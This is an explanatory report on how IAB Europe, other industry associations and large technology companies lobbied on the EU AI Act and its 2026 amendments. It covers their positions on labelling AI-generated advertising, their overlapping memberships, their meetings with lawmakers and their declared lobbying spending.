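# IAB Europe and the Industry Lobbying on the EU AI Act

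## What is IAB Europe, and who else lobbied on the AI Act?

The Interactive Advertising Bureau Europe (IAB Europe) is the Brussels trade association for digital advertising. Companies or national associations fund such bodies to represent their shared interests to lawmakers, in this case those of the European Union. Among other laws, IAB Europe lobbied on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Advertising was never the law's main subject, but several of its rules affect advertisers because they use AI to choose audiences and, increasingly, to make advertisements. Three technology associations, DigitalEurope, DOT Europe and CCIA Europe, also lobbied on the Act, as did Google, Meta and Microsoft in their own names.

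IAB Europe dates from 2002. According to *IAB Europe (Interactive Advertising Bureau Europe)*, its profile on the website of the EU's disinformation code, it includes 25 national associations with more than 5,000 members in total. These members span the whole trade, with advertisers that buy space, agencies that plan the buying, publishers that sell the space, and advertising technology ("ad tech") firms that run the auctions and measurement in between. Individual companies can also join IAB Europe directly. Lobbying is only part of its work. Several of the staff listed in its *About Us* work on the Transparency & Consent Framework, a technical standard that websites use to record visitors' choices about tracking and pass them on to ad tech firms.

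IAB Europe's members analyse EU proposals and shape the association's strategy towards the EU institutions through a Policy Committee, chaired by Jacob Dexe of IAB Sweden. The vice-chair, Emma Ascroft of Yahoo, explains in IAB Europe's *European Policy in Digital Advertising* that the committee lets very different companies "voice the industry's interests as one". A committee with that aim probably focuses over time on the points that a newspaper publisher and Google can agree on.

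IAB Europe's AI Working Group belongs to the Advertising & Media Committee, which, according to IAB Europe's *Driving Progress* (2025), began work in March 2025 and deals with commercial and technological questions. In July 2025 the group nonetheless issued a whitepaper with recommendations to lawmakers. Wakefield (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Europe's Digital Advertising Frontier*, thanked Google, Meta, WPP Media, Criteo, Verve, Adform, Scope3 and the German association BVDW for their contributions. Tobias Kellner of Google and Katharina Jäger of BVDW have co-led the group since December 2025 (IAB Europe, *Announcing the New Co-Working Group Leads of Our AI Working Group*, 2025).

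Negotiators settled the main text of the AI Act in December 2023, more than a year before the working group took its present form. Its papers could influence how the Commission applied and amended the law, but not the original agreement.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Some other systems must meet transparency requirements, and most AI in everyday use faces hardly any requirements. General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and underlie today's chatbots, have separate rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added them during the negotiations.

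| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | The trilogue (closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission) ends in a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The bans in Article 5 begin to apply |
| August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
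| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| July 2026 | The AI omnibus enters into force |
| August 2026 | Article 50, on transparency, begins to apply |
| December 2027 | The duties for high-risk systems in listed areas begin to apply |
| August 2028 | The duties for high-risk systems in regulated products begin to apply |

The Digital Omnibus, a package to amend many EU digital laws at once, consists of two separate proposals, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). One of them, the AI omnibus, amended the AI Act, mainly by delaying the high-risk duties for listed areas, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Providers of generative systems already on the market also got until 2 December 2026 to meet the duty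 to mark the systems' output. The changes the Council approved in June 2026 also include a new ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office gained sole supervision of AI systems inside very large online platforms, which matters far more to Google and Meta than to a small ad tech firm.

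The other proposal concerns data, privacy and cybersecurity. It would narrow the definition of personal data, change the rules on cookies and confirm that companies can develop AI with personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. These changes matter a lot to advertisers, arguably more than anything in the AI Act. Rijo noted that the proposal had not yet reached a trilogue in October 2026.

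Four parts of the AI Act matter most for advertising, and an invented campaign shows where each starts to apply. A shoe company uses one AI system to analyze people's browsing and purchases and predict who will want running shoes. This is profiling, which means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A second system generates the picture in the advertisement.

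The ban on manipulation probably wouldn't cover this campaign. Article 5 forbids AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also forbids AI that exploits people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation to similar effect. A recital, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, adds that common and lawful commercial practices, for instance in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The ban could apply if a lender used the same kind of profiling to find people in financial distress and press ruinous loans on them.

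Whether the targeting system is high-risk depends first on its area of use. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant areas, which include hiring and credit scoring but not selling shoes. The annex expressly mentions placing targeted job advertisements, so the system would fall within a listed area if the company used it to choose who sees an advertisement for warehouse jobs. Article 6 exempts some systems in these areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. This rule on profiling applies only to systems in a listed area, so it does not make all targeted advertising high-risk.

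The rules on general-purpose AI models would apply to the provider of the model behind the image generator, not to the shoe company. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The GPAI Code, a voluntary code from 2025, helps providers comply. Google, Meta and Microsoft have a direct stake in these rules, but most buyers and sellers of advertising do not.

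Article 50 could apply to both businesses. The provider of the image generator must mark the picture as artificial in a machine-readable form. The shoe company must tell viewers if the picture is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fabricated photograph of a real sprinter wearing the shoes would need a label, unlike a cartoon fox. It is less clear whether a lifelike picture of an invented runner would need one. The Transparency Code, a second voluntary code, dates from 2026 and covers marking and labelling.

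### The other associations

DigitalEurope is the broadest of the technology associations. Its members include 45 national trade associations and 137 companies from fields such as information technology, telecoms and consumer electronics. Google, Meta and Microsoft have been corporate members.

DOT Europe is narrower and represents internet companies. It began in 2000 as the European Digital Media Association and relaunched under its present name in 2020, according to LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe*, which republishes its entry in the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of lobbying organisations. A DOT Europe membership list has 21 names, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Spotify, Mozilla and the online marketplace Etsy.

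CCIA Europe is the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a US trade association founded in 1972 and based in Washington. The office opened in 2009, according to CCIA, and now employs an AI policy lead.

Two other groups work in fields closer to IAB Europe's. FEDMA, the Federation of European Data and Marketing, represents companies that use data to market directly to people. BVDW, the German Association for the Digital Economy, represents Germany within the IAB network and has a seat on IAB Europe's board.

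The same large companies appear in many of these bodies. IAB Europe's members elected the present board in May 2025, with ten seats for national associations and ten for companies. Google and Microsoft's advertising division each took one company seat (IAB Europe, 2025), and Meta took none. Paul Farrow, who works on privacy in Microsoft's advertising business, has since taken over its seat. In September 2025, Google manager Chiara Odelli also joined the six-person executive committee, which advises the board and the chief executive.

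| Company | IAB Europe | DigitalEurope | DOT Europe | CCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Seats on the board and executive committee; co-lead of the AI Working Group | Member | Member; a vice-presidency in 2025 | Member in 2021 |
| Meta | Member of the AI Working Group; no board seat | Member | Member | Member in 2021, as Facebook |
| Microsoft | Board seat | Member | Member | Apparently not a member |

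The evidence for the CCIA entries is weaker than for the others. Google and Facebook appeared on CCIA's January 2021 member list. LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* includes DigitalEurope and DOT Europe among Microsoft's declared memberships for 2024, but CCIA does not appear where it would fall alphabetically.

People also link the associations. Townsend Feehan, IAB Europe's chief executive, worked in Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs department in Brussels and once represented the company on IAB Europe's board. Jonathan Murray, the chief operating officer, held leadership roles at DigitalEurope. DOT Europe's *2025 Annual Report* lists Ascroft, the vice-chair of IAB Europe's Policy Committee, as a DOT Europe board member. Kellner leads the AI Working Group for Google and has board roles at BVDW and at Bitkom, a large German digital association that belongs to DigitalEurope.

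### Several channels, but whose voice?

A company in several associations can put its case to lawmakers more than once. Meta's own register entry for 2023, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, lists the AI Act among the files the company worked on, and Meta could press the same points through DOT Europe. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, argued that the largest companies lobbied this way on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, supplementing their own lobbyists with a network of law firms, consultants, think tanks and trade associations. An official who would discount a request from Google may also listen more readily when it comes from a body that represents newspapers and advertising agencies as well.

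This does not prove that Google or Microsoft controls IAB Europe. Together they hold two of twenty board seats. On the executive committee, Google's Odelli sits with Reyes Justribó of IAB Spain as chair and Rhys Nölke of the German media group Bertelsmann as vice-chair, according to IAB Europe (2025). Another member, Thomas Duhr, works for Ad Alliance, an advertising sales house that belongs to Bertelsmann's RTL group, so Bertelsmann has more seats on the committee than Google. But seats are an imperfect measure of influence. A company with staff to spare can write the drafts that others only comment on, and Google's co-leadership of the AI Working Group may be worth more to it than a vote on the board.

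The members also want different things. Magnite, PubMatic and Index Exchange, all on the board, help publishers sell advertising space and compete with Google for that business. The German publisher Axel Springer also has a seat, and its director's biography lists Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to replace tracking cookies that has since been largely abandoned, among the changes that keep him busy. The AI Act raised a further conflict over copyright. DOT Europe wanted to preserve an existing copyright exception as the legal basis for training AI, while the creative industries complained that they could not enforce their rights against AI developers. Publishers own the kind of material covered by this dispute. An association with both sides on its board has good reason to say little about copyright and concentrate on shared concerns, such as keeping ordinary ad targeting out of the strictest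 rules.

In a February 2026 reply, DigitalEurope (2026) called it incorrect to say that it represents only or primarily "Big Tech", since large technology companies are a small part of its membership. The reply is fair about the numbers, but it leaves open how much influence each member has when the association decides its position.

DigitalEurope was answering Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying of the EU institutions. LobbyControl, its frequent partner, does similar work from Germany, and the two run LobbyFacts together. Both want tighter limits on corporate lobbying, so they have a stake in showing that it is powerful, and their evidence needs reading with some care. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20* lists the organisations in the lobby networks of twenty top companies. It includes CCIA, DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, but also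 Cosmetics Europe and a conference on data protection. An entry shows that an organisation has a tie to a company, but not that the tie mattered for any particular law. The LobbyFacts figures are a different kind of evidence, because lobbyists declare the spending themselves and the Commission publishes the meetings.

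## What did IAB Europe ask for, and how did it differ from the technology lobby?

IAB Europe's earliest known requests on the AI Act date from July 2025, almost a year after the law entered into force. The technology associations had been sending requests to lawmakers since 2021. IAB Europe also asked for less than they did. It accepted the Act's basic design and objected mainly to the labelling of AI-generated content. In 2026 it put its effort into privacy and cookie rules.

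### IAB Europe from 2021 to 2024

No IAB Europe response to the Commission's 2021 proposal has turned up, nor has a position paper on the AI Act from the years of negotiation. Such a paper may still exist, because IAB Europe's online list of positions has a heading for artificial intelligence, and members have to log in to see the latest positions.

The technology associations' positions are better documented. In August 2021, DigitalEurope (2021) welcomed the proposal in its initial findings and promised detailed recommendations later. In September, DOT Europe (2021) asked lawmakers to make the definitions more focused and to avoid impractical rules on training data. On 4 October, CCIA and nine other organisations issued the *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act* (2021), which IAB Europe did not sign.

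That month, IAB Europe was busy with a different issue, a campaign the Greens/EFA group in Parliament had launched to ban the use of personal data in advertising. IAB Europe (2021) complained that the campaign described much of the internet economy as "manipulation", and urged lawmakers to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead of adding a ban. It also rejected the campaign's proposed alternative, contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the page rather than the reader. It argued that even contextual advertisements need personal data for delivery and measurement.

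The campaign came during talks on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In March 2022, as negotiators turned to its advertising rules, IAB Europe's *DSA Trilogues* (2022) stressed the value of data-driven marketing. IAB Europe (2022) then published its views on the Data Act, a law on access to data. In spring 2023 it followed up with a letter to several members of Parliament, according to AIG (2023), an advertising trade newsletter. The newsletter also covered a planned law on political advertising, but the warning about that law's unintended consequences came from Konrad Shek of the Advertising Association, another trade body.

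These priorities make commercial sense because a ban on personal data would have removed the basis of much of the members' business, while the AI Act proposal did not affect most ad targeting. IAB Europe may also have been content to leave AI to the technology associations, which already represented its largest members.

In June 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act, IAB Europe set out principles for the new legislative term. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024), its main message was that the EU should implement existing rules before making new ones. AI was still a minor subject for IAB Europe. In early 2025, its policy page showed many items on privacy and platform rules but only one on AI policy, from its *Policy Matters* series.

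### The July 2025 whitepaper

The whitepaper that Wakefield introduced is partly a showcase for members' products, such as Google's Performance Max, which automates bidding, ad placement and ad production. The policy recommendations fill two pages.

The working group wrote that most uses of AI in digital advertising fall outside the high-risk class, and that the sector therefore lies largely outside the Act's immediate scope. Most uses do fall outside that class, with exceptions such as targeted job advertisements, but the conclusion about scope goes too far. Article 50 applies whatever the risk class, and the working group objected to that article a few pages later.

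It set lawmakers five priorities:

1. Apply the AI Act proportionately, and align its risk assessments with those under the GDPR so that companies don't do the same work twice.
2. Give smaller companies templates, auditing protocols and simple guidance.
3. Support partnerships between industry, universities and public authorities, including co-regulation for particular sectors.
4. Secure access to computing power and data, and invest in European open-source models.
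5. Make transparency duties depend on context and risk, so that they don't burden companies unnecessarily.

Most of these requests could have come from almost any business association. The working group asked for guidance, investment and cooperation, and did not propose changes to the banned practices or the high-risk list. It made no request about the duties of general-purpose model providers, even though Google and Meta contributed to the paper. It conceded that Europe would probably not lead in such models and recommended specialised ones, for instance to deliver advertisements based on what people intend to buy. Its only objection to a particular article of the Act concerned labelling.

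IAB Europe has also cited the AI Act as a reason not to regulate further. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that may cover manipulative design. In a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, IAB Europe named the AI Act among the laws that already deal with the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the whitepaper's position that advertising lies largely outside the AI Act. If that is right, the Act can't do much about manipulative advertising. Its ban on manipulation also requires significant harm, and few misleading buttons or pushy offers would meet that test.

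### Does the case against labelling hold up?

The working group argued that AI-generated content in advertising is often clearly fictional and under human supervision, so a label may be unnecessary. It added that labels could cause "banner blindness", where people see so many that they stop noticing them, and an "implied truth effect", where people who get used to labels wrongly assume that anything without one is truthful. For this passage, it cited only a May 2025 discussion paper by another lobby group, ZAW, the umbrella body of the German advertising industry. It offered no independent evidence that AI labels have these effects.

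The point about fiction is weak, since the deepfake definition already excludes images that nobody would take for real. Human supervision matters for text, where the Act waives the label after human review, but not for pictures. Even if a manager has approved a picture, viewers still won't know that the customer in it doesn't exist. ZAW (2026) concluded in its guidance for advertisers that advertising copy should fall outside the labelling duty altogether, which leaves images, audio and video.

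Banner blindness is a more serious worry. The Commission warned of it in its draft guidelines of May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But it applies only to labels that people see. Viewers cannot see the machine-readable marks that providers must add, so the argument supports at most a narrower duty for advertisers.

The implied truth effect weakens the industry's case for an exemption. If people assume that unlabelled pictures are real, every exemption adds artificial pictures that they will misjudge, and consistent labelling would reduce this error. Someone worried about both effects might still want labels only on content that could seriously mislead, but advertising would then have to be judged by the same test as everything else.

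In July 2025, the working group could fairly complain that Article 50 was unclear. The deepfake definition covers objects and places as well as people, so a generated living room might have counted as one. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, advertising agencies waited until 2026 for draft guidelines to confirm that the duty applied to them. The final guidelines are more specific and, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, appear not to cover a real car shown against a generated background, provided the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car.

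The argument for labelling starts from the purpose of Article 50, which the European Commission describes as countering deception and manipulation. A convincing fake customer can help advertisers persuade people. According to The Next Web's *Retailers want AI-generated ads exempt from EU transparency rules*, transparency advocates believe people have a right to know when the faces and voices selling to them are synthetic. They see an exemption for advertising as a loophole in one of the areas where synthetic content is most likely to mislead.

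Advertisers also have a financial reason to dislike labels. Researchers at NYU Stern found that disclosing the use of generative AI cut an advertisement's click-through rate by 31.5%, according to PPC Land (2026). The US association IAB, which is separate from IAB Europe, cited this as a reason not to label everything. The result could equally support labelling, because it suggests that many people care how an advertisement was made. But people may also dislike the label itself, even on an honest picture, so the figure alone can't settle whether advertisements should be labelled.

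Existing law weakens both sides' more dramatic claims. *Labelling deepfakes under EU law* argues that EU rules on misleading advertising and unfair commercial practices can also require a label on AI-generated content. EASA (2026), which represents advertising self-regulators, pointed out that their codes apply however an advertisement was made. An exemption from Article 50 would therefore not legalise a fake picture of what a shoe can do. It would mainly affect advertisements that are accurate about the product but show an invented person or event as real.

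Others in the industry have been more open to labels. After the duty began to apply, FEDMA's *EU AI Labeling rules* (2026) called the duty's objective understandable and in many cases justified, but insisted that transparency is not the same as trust. The think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that disclosure is a useful start but does not protect people sufficiently.

EuroCommerce, a retail association whose members include Amazon, H&M and Ikea, went further than IAB Europe. In June 2026 it wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, asking for the deepfake definition to exclude AI-generated advertisements that are "not intended to mislead users", such as a sofa in a generated living room, according to Claims Journal's *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026). Otherwise, it argued, retailers would have to label so much that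 the labels would lose their value.

The sofa example supports the retailers' case, but their proposed test is poor. Whether a picture looks authentic depends on the viewer, and only the advertiser knows the intention behind it. H&M and Zara already use AI-generated clones of models. A shop could use one without meaning to mislead anybody, and customers could still mistake it for a photograph that shows how a dress fits. IAB Europe's request for duties that depend on context and risk was vaguer than the EuroCommerce proposal but easier to defend.

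CCIA Europe was also concerned about too many labels, and it raised a technical concern. Participants at a roundtable it hosted in December 2025 discussed how to avoid "labelling fatigue" and technical requirements that would soon be out of date (CCIA Europe's *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025)). The technical concern matters most to companies that build AI generators and have to mark their output. Some of these companies belong to IAB Europe, but it argued mainly from the perspective of those who publish the advertisements.

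### What the technology associations wanted

The technology associations tried to change the core of the Act. In the October 2021 *Joint Letter*, CCIA and its co-signatories said the definition of AI was too broad because it covered common statistical methods. They wanted lawmakers to base the high-risk class on measurable harm, and questioned whether that class should include software that allocates tasks to workers. They also said it was impossible to guarantee that training data would be "free of any errors", and opposed the proposed rule on disclosing source code to authorities.

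Their request about general-purpose tools mattered most in the later debate. A company may offer a model that thousands of customers build into their own products. The signatories argued that if one of those customers uses it for something high-risk, the original provider often has neither the knowledge nor the means to meet the Act's requirements. Their example was an open tool for detecting deepfakes that a police force starts to use. This is a real problem, but the customer usually can't inspect how the provider trained the model, so shifting the duties to the customer may leave nobody able to fulfil them. CCIA members such as Google and Facebook stood to gain from lighter duties on providers.

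As Parliament prepared its position, fourteen organisations, including EuroCommerce and the software association BSA, urged it not to stray too far from the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*. That text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so staying close to it would have favoured the providers of those models.

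During the trilogue, the associations' common phrase was "risk-based approach". CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) put it at the top of its recommendations in July. DOT Europe (2023) used it in an October letter to the negotiators, which expressed concern about recent changes to the law's "fundamental building blocks". The phrase had practical consequences, because if duties depend on the risk of a particular use, it is harder to justify rules for a model that has no particular use yet. Parliament had also proposed to class the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, which would have directly affected DOT Europe's members Meta and Google.

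| Issue | IAB Europe | Technology associations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Noted that most advertising uses fall outside the class; asked for proportionate application | Asked for a narrower class and more practical requirements (2021); asked to move regulated products to sectoral rules (2026) |
| General-purpose models | Asked for investment in open-source models and computing power | Asked for lighter duties on providers whose customers choose the use (2021) |
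| Labelling | Asked for duties that depend on context and risk | Warned of labelling fatigue (2025); asked for a longer grace period (2026) |
| Personal data | Asked for a clearer definition of personal data and fewer consent requests | CCIA Europe gave priority to the use of data for AI training (2026) |

### The 2026 omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus gave every association a second chance to seek changes. DigitalEurope led the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* of 12 March 2026. Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act* reported that 45 associations backed it, though a copy on DigitalEurope's website lists 48. They include associations of car, medical device and machinery makers, but not IAB Europe, CCIA Europe or DOT Europe.

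The signatories' main request was to move products that already have their own safety laws from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so that sectoral laws and authorities would deal with the AI requirements. Otherwise, a machinery manufacturer that added an AI safety function would have to prove compliance with both the machinery rules and the AI Act. They cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized company could pay up to €319,000 at first for a high-risk system, and up to €150,000 a year after that. Costs like these explain why manufacturers cared much more about the issue than most advertisers did.

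They also wanted a separate, quick law to postpone the deadlines, which would have left more time to negotiate everything else. DigitalEurope had warned in February that rushing the omnibus through with only light amendments would be a "historic mistake".

Fifteen associations signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 10 April, among them CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, FEDMA and BVDW. DigitalEurope did not sign, but the car makers' association ACEA signed both statements. The April group supported the same change to Annex I, yet called for a swift agreement on the whole package. It also asked for a twelve-month grace period for marking AI-generated content, and for this relief to cover new systems and deepfake labels. The final law gave providers of existing systems four months.

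IAB Europe's absence from the April list is surprising, because labelling was the part of the AI Act it had openly criticised. Opposition among its members probably doesn't fully explain the absence, since BVDW, which contributed to the whitepaper, signed the statement. IAB Europe may have thought that others were handling the matter, or preferred to focus on the other half of the omnibus.

Its public work in those months points to the other half. In February, IAB Europe (2026) summarised its position paper on the Digital Omnibus without mentioning the AI Act. The summary dealt with consent and the definition of personal data. IAB Europe wanted the definition to depend on whether a given organisation could realistically identify someone, in line with a recent ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. It also wanted companies to be able to use data for low-risk operations without asking for consent.

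IAB Europe objected most strongly to two proposed additions to the GDPR. Article 88a would bring the cookie rules into that law and, among other things, stop websites from asking for consent again for six months after a user refuses. Article 88b would let people set their choice once, for instance in their browser, and have it sent to websites automatically. IAB Europe called such centralised consent technically unworkable and warned that it would harm ad-funded services.

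It brought allies together around these articles. IAB Europe and FEDMA signed the *Joint statement Digital Omnibus Article 88b* alongside newspaper and magazine publishers and the World Federation of Advertisers. In March IAB Europe held a roundtable on both articles with officials from the Commission and the Danish government. In June it publicised an open letter from 45 companies, *Ensuring that the Digital Omnibus Truly Delivers Simplification* (2026), which also opposed the articles as drafted.

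IAB Europe's *Getting the Digital Omnibus Right* (2026), an account of the roundtable, opposes centralised consent on legal and commercial grounds. It argues that a single browser setting can't ensure the specific and informed consent the GDPR requires, and that fewer people would consent. A drop in consent would hurt publishers, but it may also mean that many people now click "accept" only to get rid of a banner.

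The other associations had different priorities. CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) opened with changes to the GDPR "for the AI era", including the legal basis for training AI on personal data. FEDMA combined both agendas. Its *Digital & AI Omnibus Proposal* (2026) rejected Article 88b and took positions on two changes to the AI Act, concerning staff training in AI and the use of sensitive data to detect bias.

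FEDMA's objection to Article 88b also points to a possible conflict inside IAB Europe. FEDMA warned that the article would give more power to the US companies behind over 90% of the European browser market. Google and Microsoft make two of the main browsers, so they could gain influence over other companies' access to users' consent. But both also sell advertising and could lose money if fewer people agreed to tracking. Microsoft's head of EU government affairs, Lorelien Hoet, moderated both sessions of the March roundtable.

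## Who got access to lawmakers, and how much did they spend?

Google had more recorded meetings on AI than any other organisation, both with members of Parliament up to January 2023 and with the top level of the Commission in 2023. Meta declares the largest lobbying budget of any company in Brussels. IAB Europe lobbied on a much smaller scale, with one full-time lobbyist and a declared budget of at least €300,000 in 2019. The public records behind these figures have large gaps, and some disclosure rules became stricter only after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

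### What the public record contains

Lobbying organisations declare information about themselves in the Transparency Register, including their yearly spending, how many lobbyists they have and the laws they track. The register had 17,269 entries in April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. Companies and business associations made up 47% of the entries and NGOs 27%. No law requires lobbyists to register, but Commission managers may now meet only those who have.

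Since December 2014 the Commission has published the meetings of commissioners, their personal staff (called cabinets) and its directors-general, who run the departments. *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025) explained that in December 2024 the Commission extended this duty to all management staff, about 1,100 more officials. They must also publish minutes. The record then listed 5,813 meetings in about four months, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission's term. Much of that increase probably comes from the wider rule, so it is weak evidence that lobbying grew. The older record left out many meetings, since a head of unit who worked on the AI Act in 2021, for example, could meet lobbyists without publishing anything.

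Parliament's records from those years have more gaps. Only rapporteurs, who lead Parliament's work on a law, and shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other political groups, had to report their meetings. Their assistants did not. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, cites one assistant who said that successful lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting. All members and their assistants must now publish their meetings, but they may still meet unregistered lobbyists. Many also list organisations under unofficial names, which makes the meetings hard to match with the register.

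The largest gap concerns the Council. When it negotiated the AI Act, national diplomats didn't have to declare their meetings with lobbyists, and many member states had no register of lobbyists' contacts with their governments. But in October 2021 Facebook told the Commission that it was in touch with member states about the Act, according to minutes that Schyns obtained.

Document requests can fill part of this gap. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that the Swedish government released papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to national governments during the trilogue. Meta's ran to 134 pages and set the company's own wording beside the three institutions' positions, article by article. But papers from one government can't show how often lobbyists met the other 26, and the right to request documents doesn't cover the meetings of individual members of Parliament.

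National lobbying registers provide a little information. Germany's covers lobbying of its parliament and federal government, and includes an entry for *Google Germany GmbH* (Bundestag, 2025). Ireland's includes some meetings with members of the European Parliament. *Deep pockets, open doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021) found that companies lobby national governments to influence decisions in Brussels with less scrutiny than they would face there.

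### Meetings about AI

Corporate Europe Observatory made two counts of meetings on AI held by members of Parliament and one of those held by senior Commission officials. For Parliament, it searched data collected from Parliament's website for AI or similar terms in several languages. It then sorted the lobbyists into types, such as industry, trade associations and civil society. The table combines industry and trade associations as "business".

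| Who met the lobbyists | Period | Meetings on AI | With business | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | 2019 to 16 January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 | 56% |
| Members of Parliament | 2023, to 12 October | 277 | 185 | 67% |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023 | 97 | 84 | 87% |

Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* gives the last two shares as 66% and 86%, apparently by rounding down.

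In an announcement carried by PYMNTS, Corporate Europe Observatory described the first count as "at least 565 meetings" with business interests on the AI Act. "At least" is right, since most members could choose whether to report meetings. But "on the AI Act" is too specific, because the search picked up any meeting about AI, including those linked to a parliamentary committee on the subject, and the period began about two years before the Commission proposed the law.

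Each group's share also depends on which meetings are counted. The 1,012 meetings include 154 with public bodies, such as government agencies, and 36 with lobbyists of unknown type. Excluding these, business had 69% of the meetings up to January 2023, and civil society and researchers had 31%.

Google led the first count with 28 meetings, and the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18. Microsoft had 14, the digital rights group EDRi 11, Meta 10 and DOT Europe 9. So civil society groups could get meetings in Parliament, although there were far fewer of them than companies.

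Members' own preferences also affected who got access. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of the meetings with industry but 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings. No member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI, which Schyns found hard to believe.

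In 2023 the timing of lobbying meetings closely matched the negotiations. March was the busiest month in Parliament, with 67 meetings, as members proposed duties for general-purpose models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four meetings that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. After Parliament adopted its position in June, lobbyists turned to the Commission, where meetings peaked in June and July.

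Civil society fared much worse at the Commission, where it had twelve of the 97 meetings in 2023 and researchers had one. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their cabinets, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day, according to Social Europe. Kergueno and colleagues found that business also had most of the Commission's published lobby meetings on digital issues as a whole, with 84% under Jean-Claude Juncker, Commission president until 2019, and 75% early in Ursula von der Leyen's first term.

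Some lobbyists had access before there was a draft law. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group on AI, whose advice it used heavily in the first draft. According to Schyns, nearly half of the group's 52 members represented businesses, including Google and IBM. Schyns called the group "dominated" by industry, which overstates these numbers, but the description is more accurate if it also counts the nine academics and civil society members with funding ties to large technology companies. One of them, Andrea Renda, held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Another, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, joined a Google advisory council while serving in the group. Both said they saw no conflict of interest, and the Commission did not consider such ties serious enough to exclude anyone.

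Business kept its advantage after the Act became law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting of the GPAI Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Of the 138 participants in five workshops the Commission held while preparing the Digital Omnibus, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

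In the first half of 2025, technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Together, that is about three meetings per working day. AI was the most common topic, and Meta met members of Parliament more often than any other company did (MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025)).

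### How much the digital industry spends

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the digital industry's declared lobbying spending every two years since 2021. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high*). The latest figure covers 733 registered organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025).

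These totals are estimates, because organisations declare a range instead of an exact sum. The campaign groups counted the lowest value of each range, except in the lowest range, where they counted €5,000, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. An association that declares €300,000–399,999 therefore adds €300,000 to the total. If everyone declared honestly, the true sum would be higher.

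But the declarations are unreliable, with some figures too high and others too low. In 2025 the two groups complained to the register's staff about suspicious entries from all industries, which led to changes worth €47.7 million. Reductions and deleted entries accounted for €45.3 million and additions for only €2.5 million, although LobbyControl stresses the nine lobby organisations, including Nestlé, that had declared much too little. For their 2026 ranking, the groups left out 16 organisations whose declared spending seemed implausibly high, none of which had a Brussels office.

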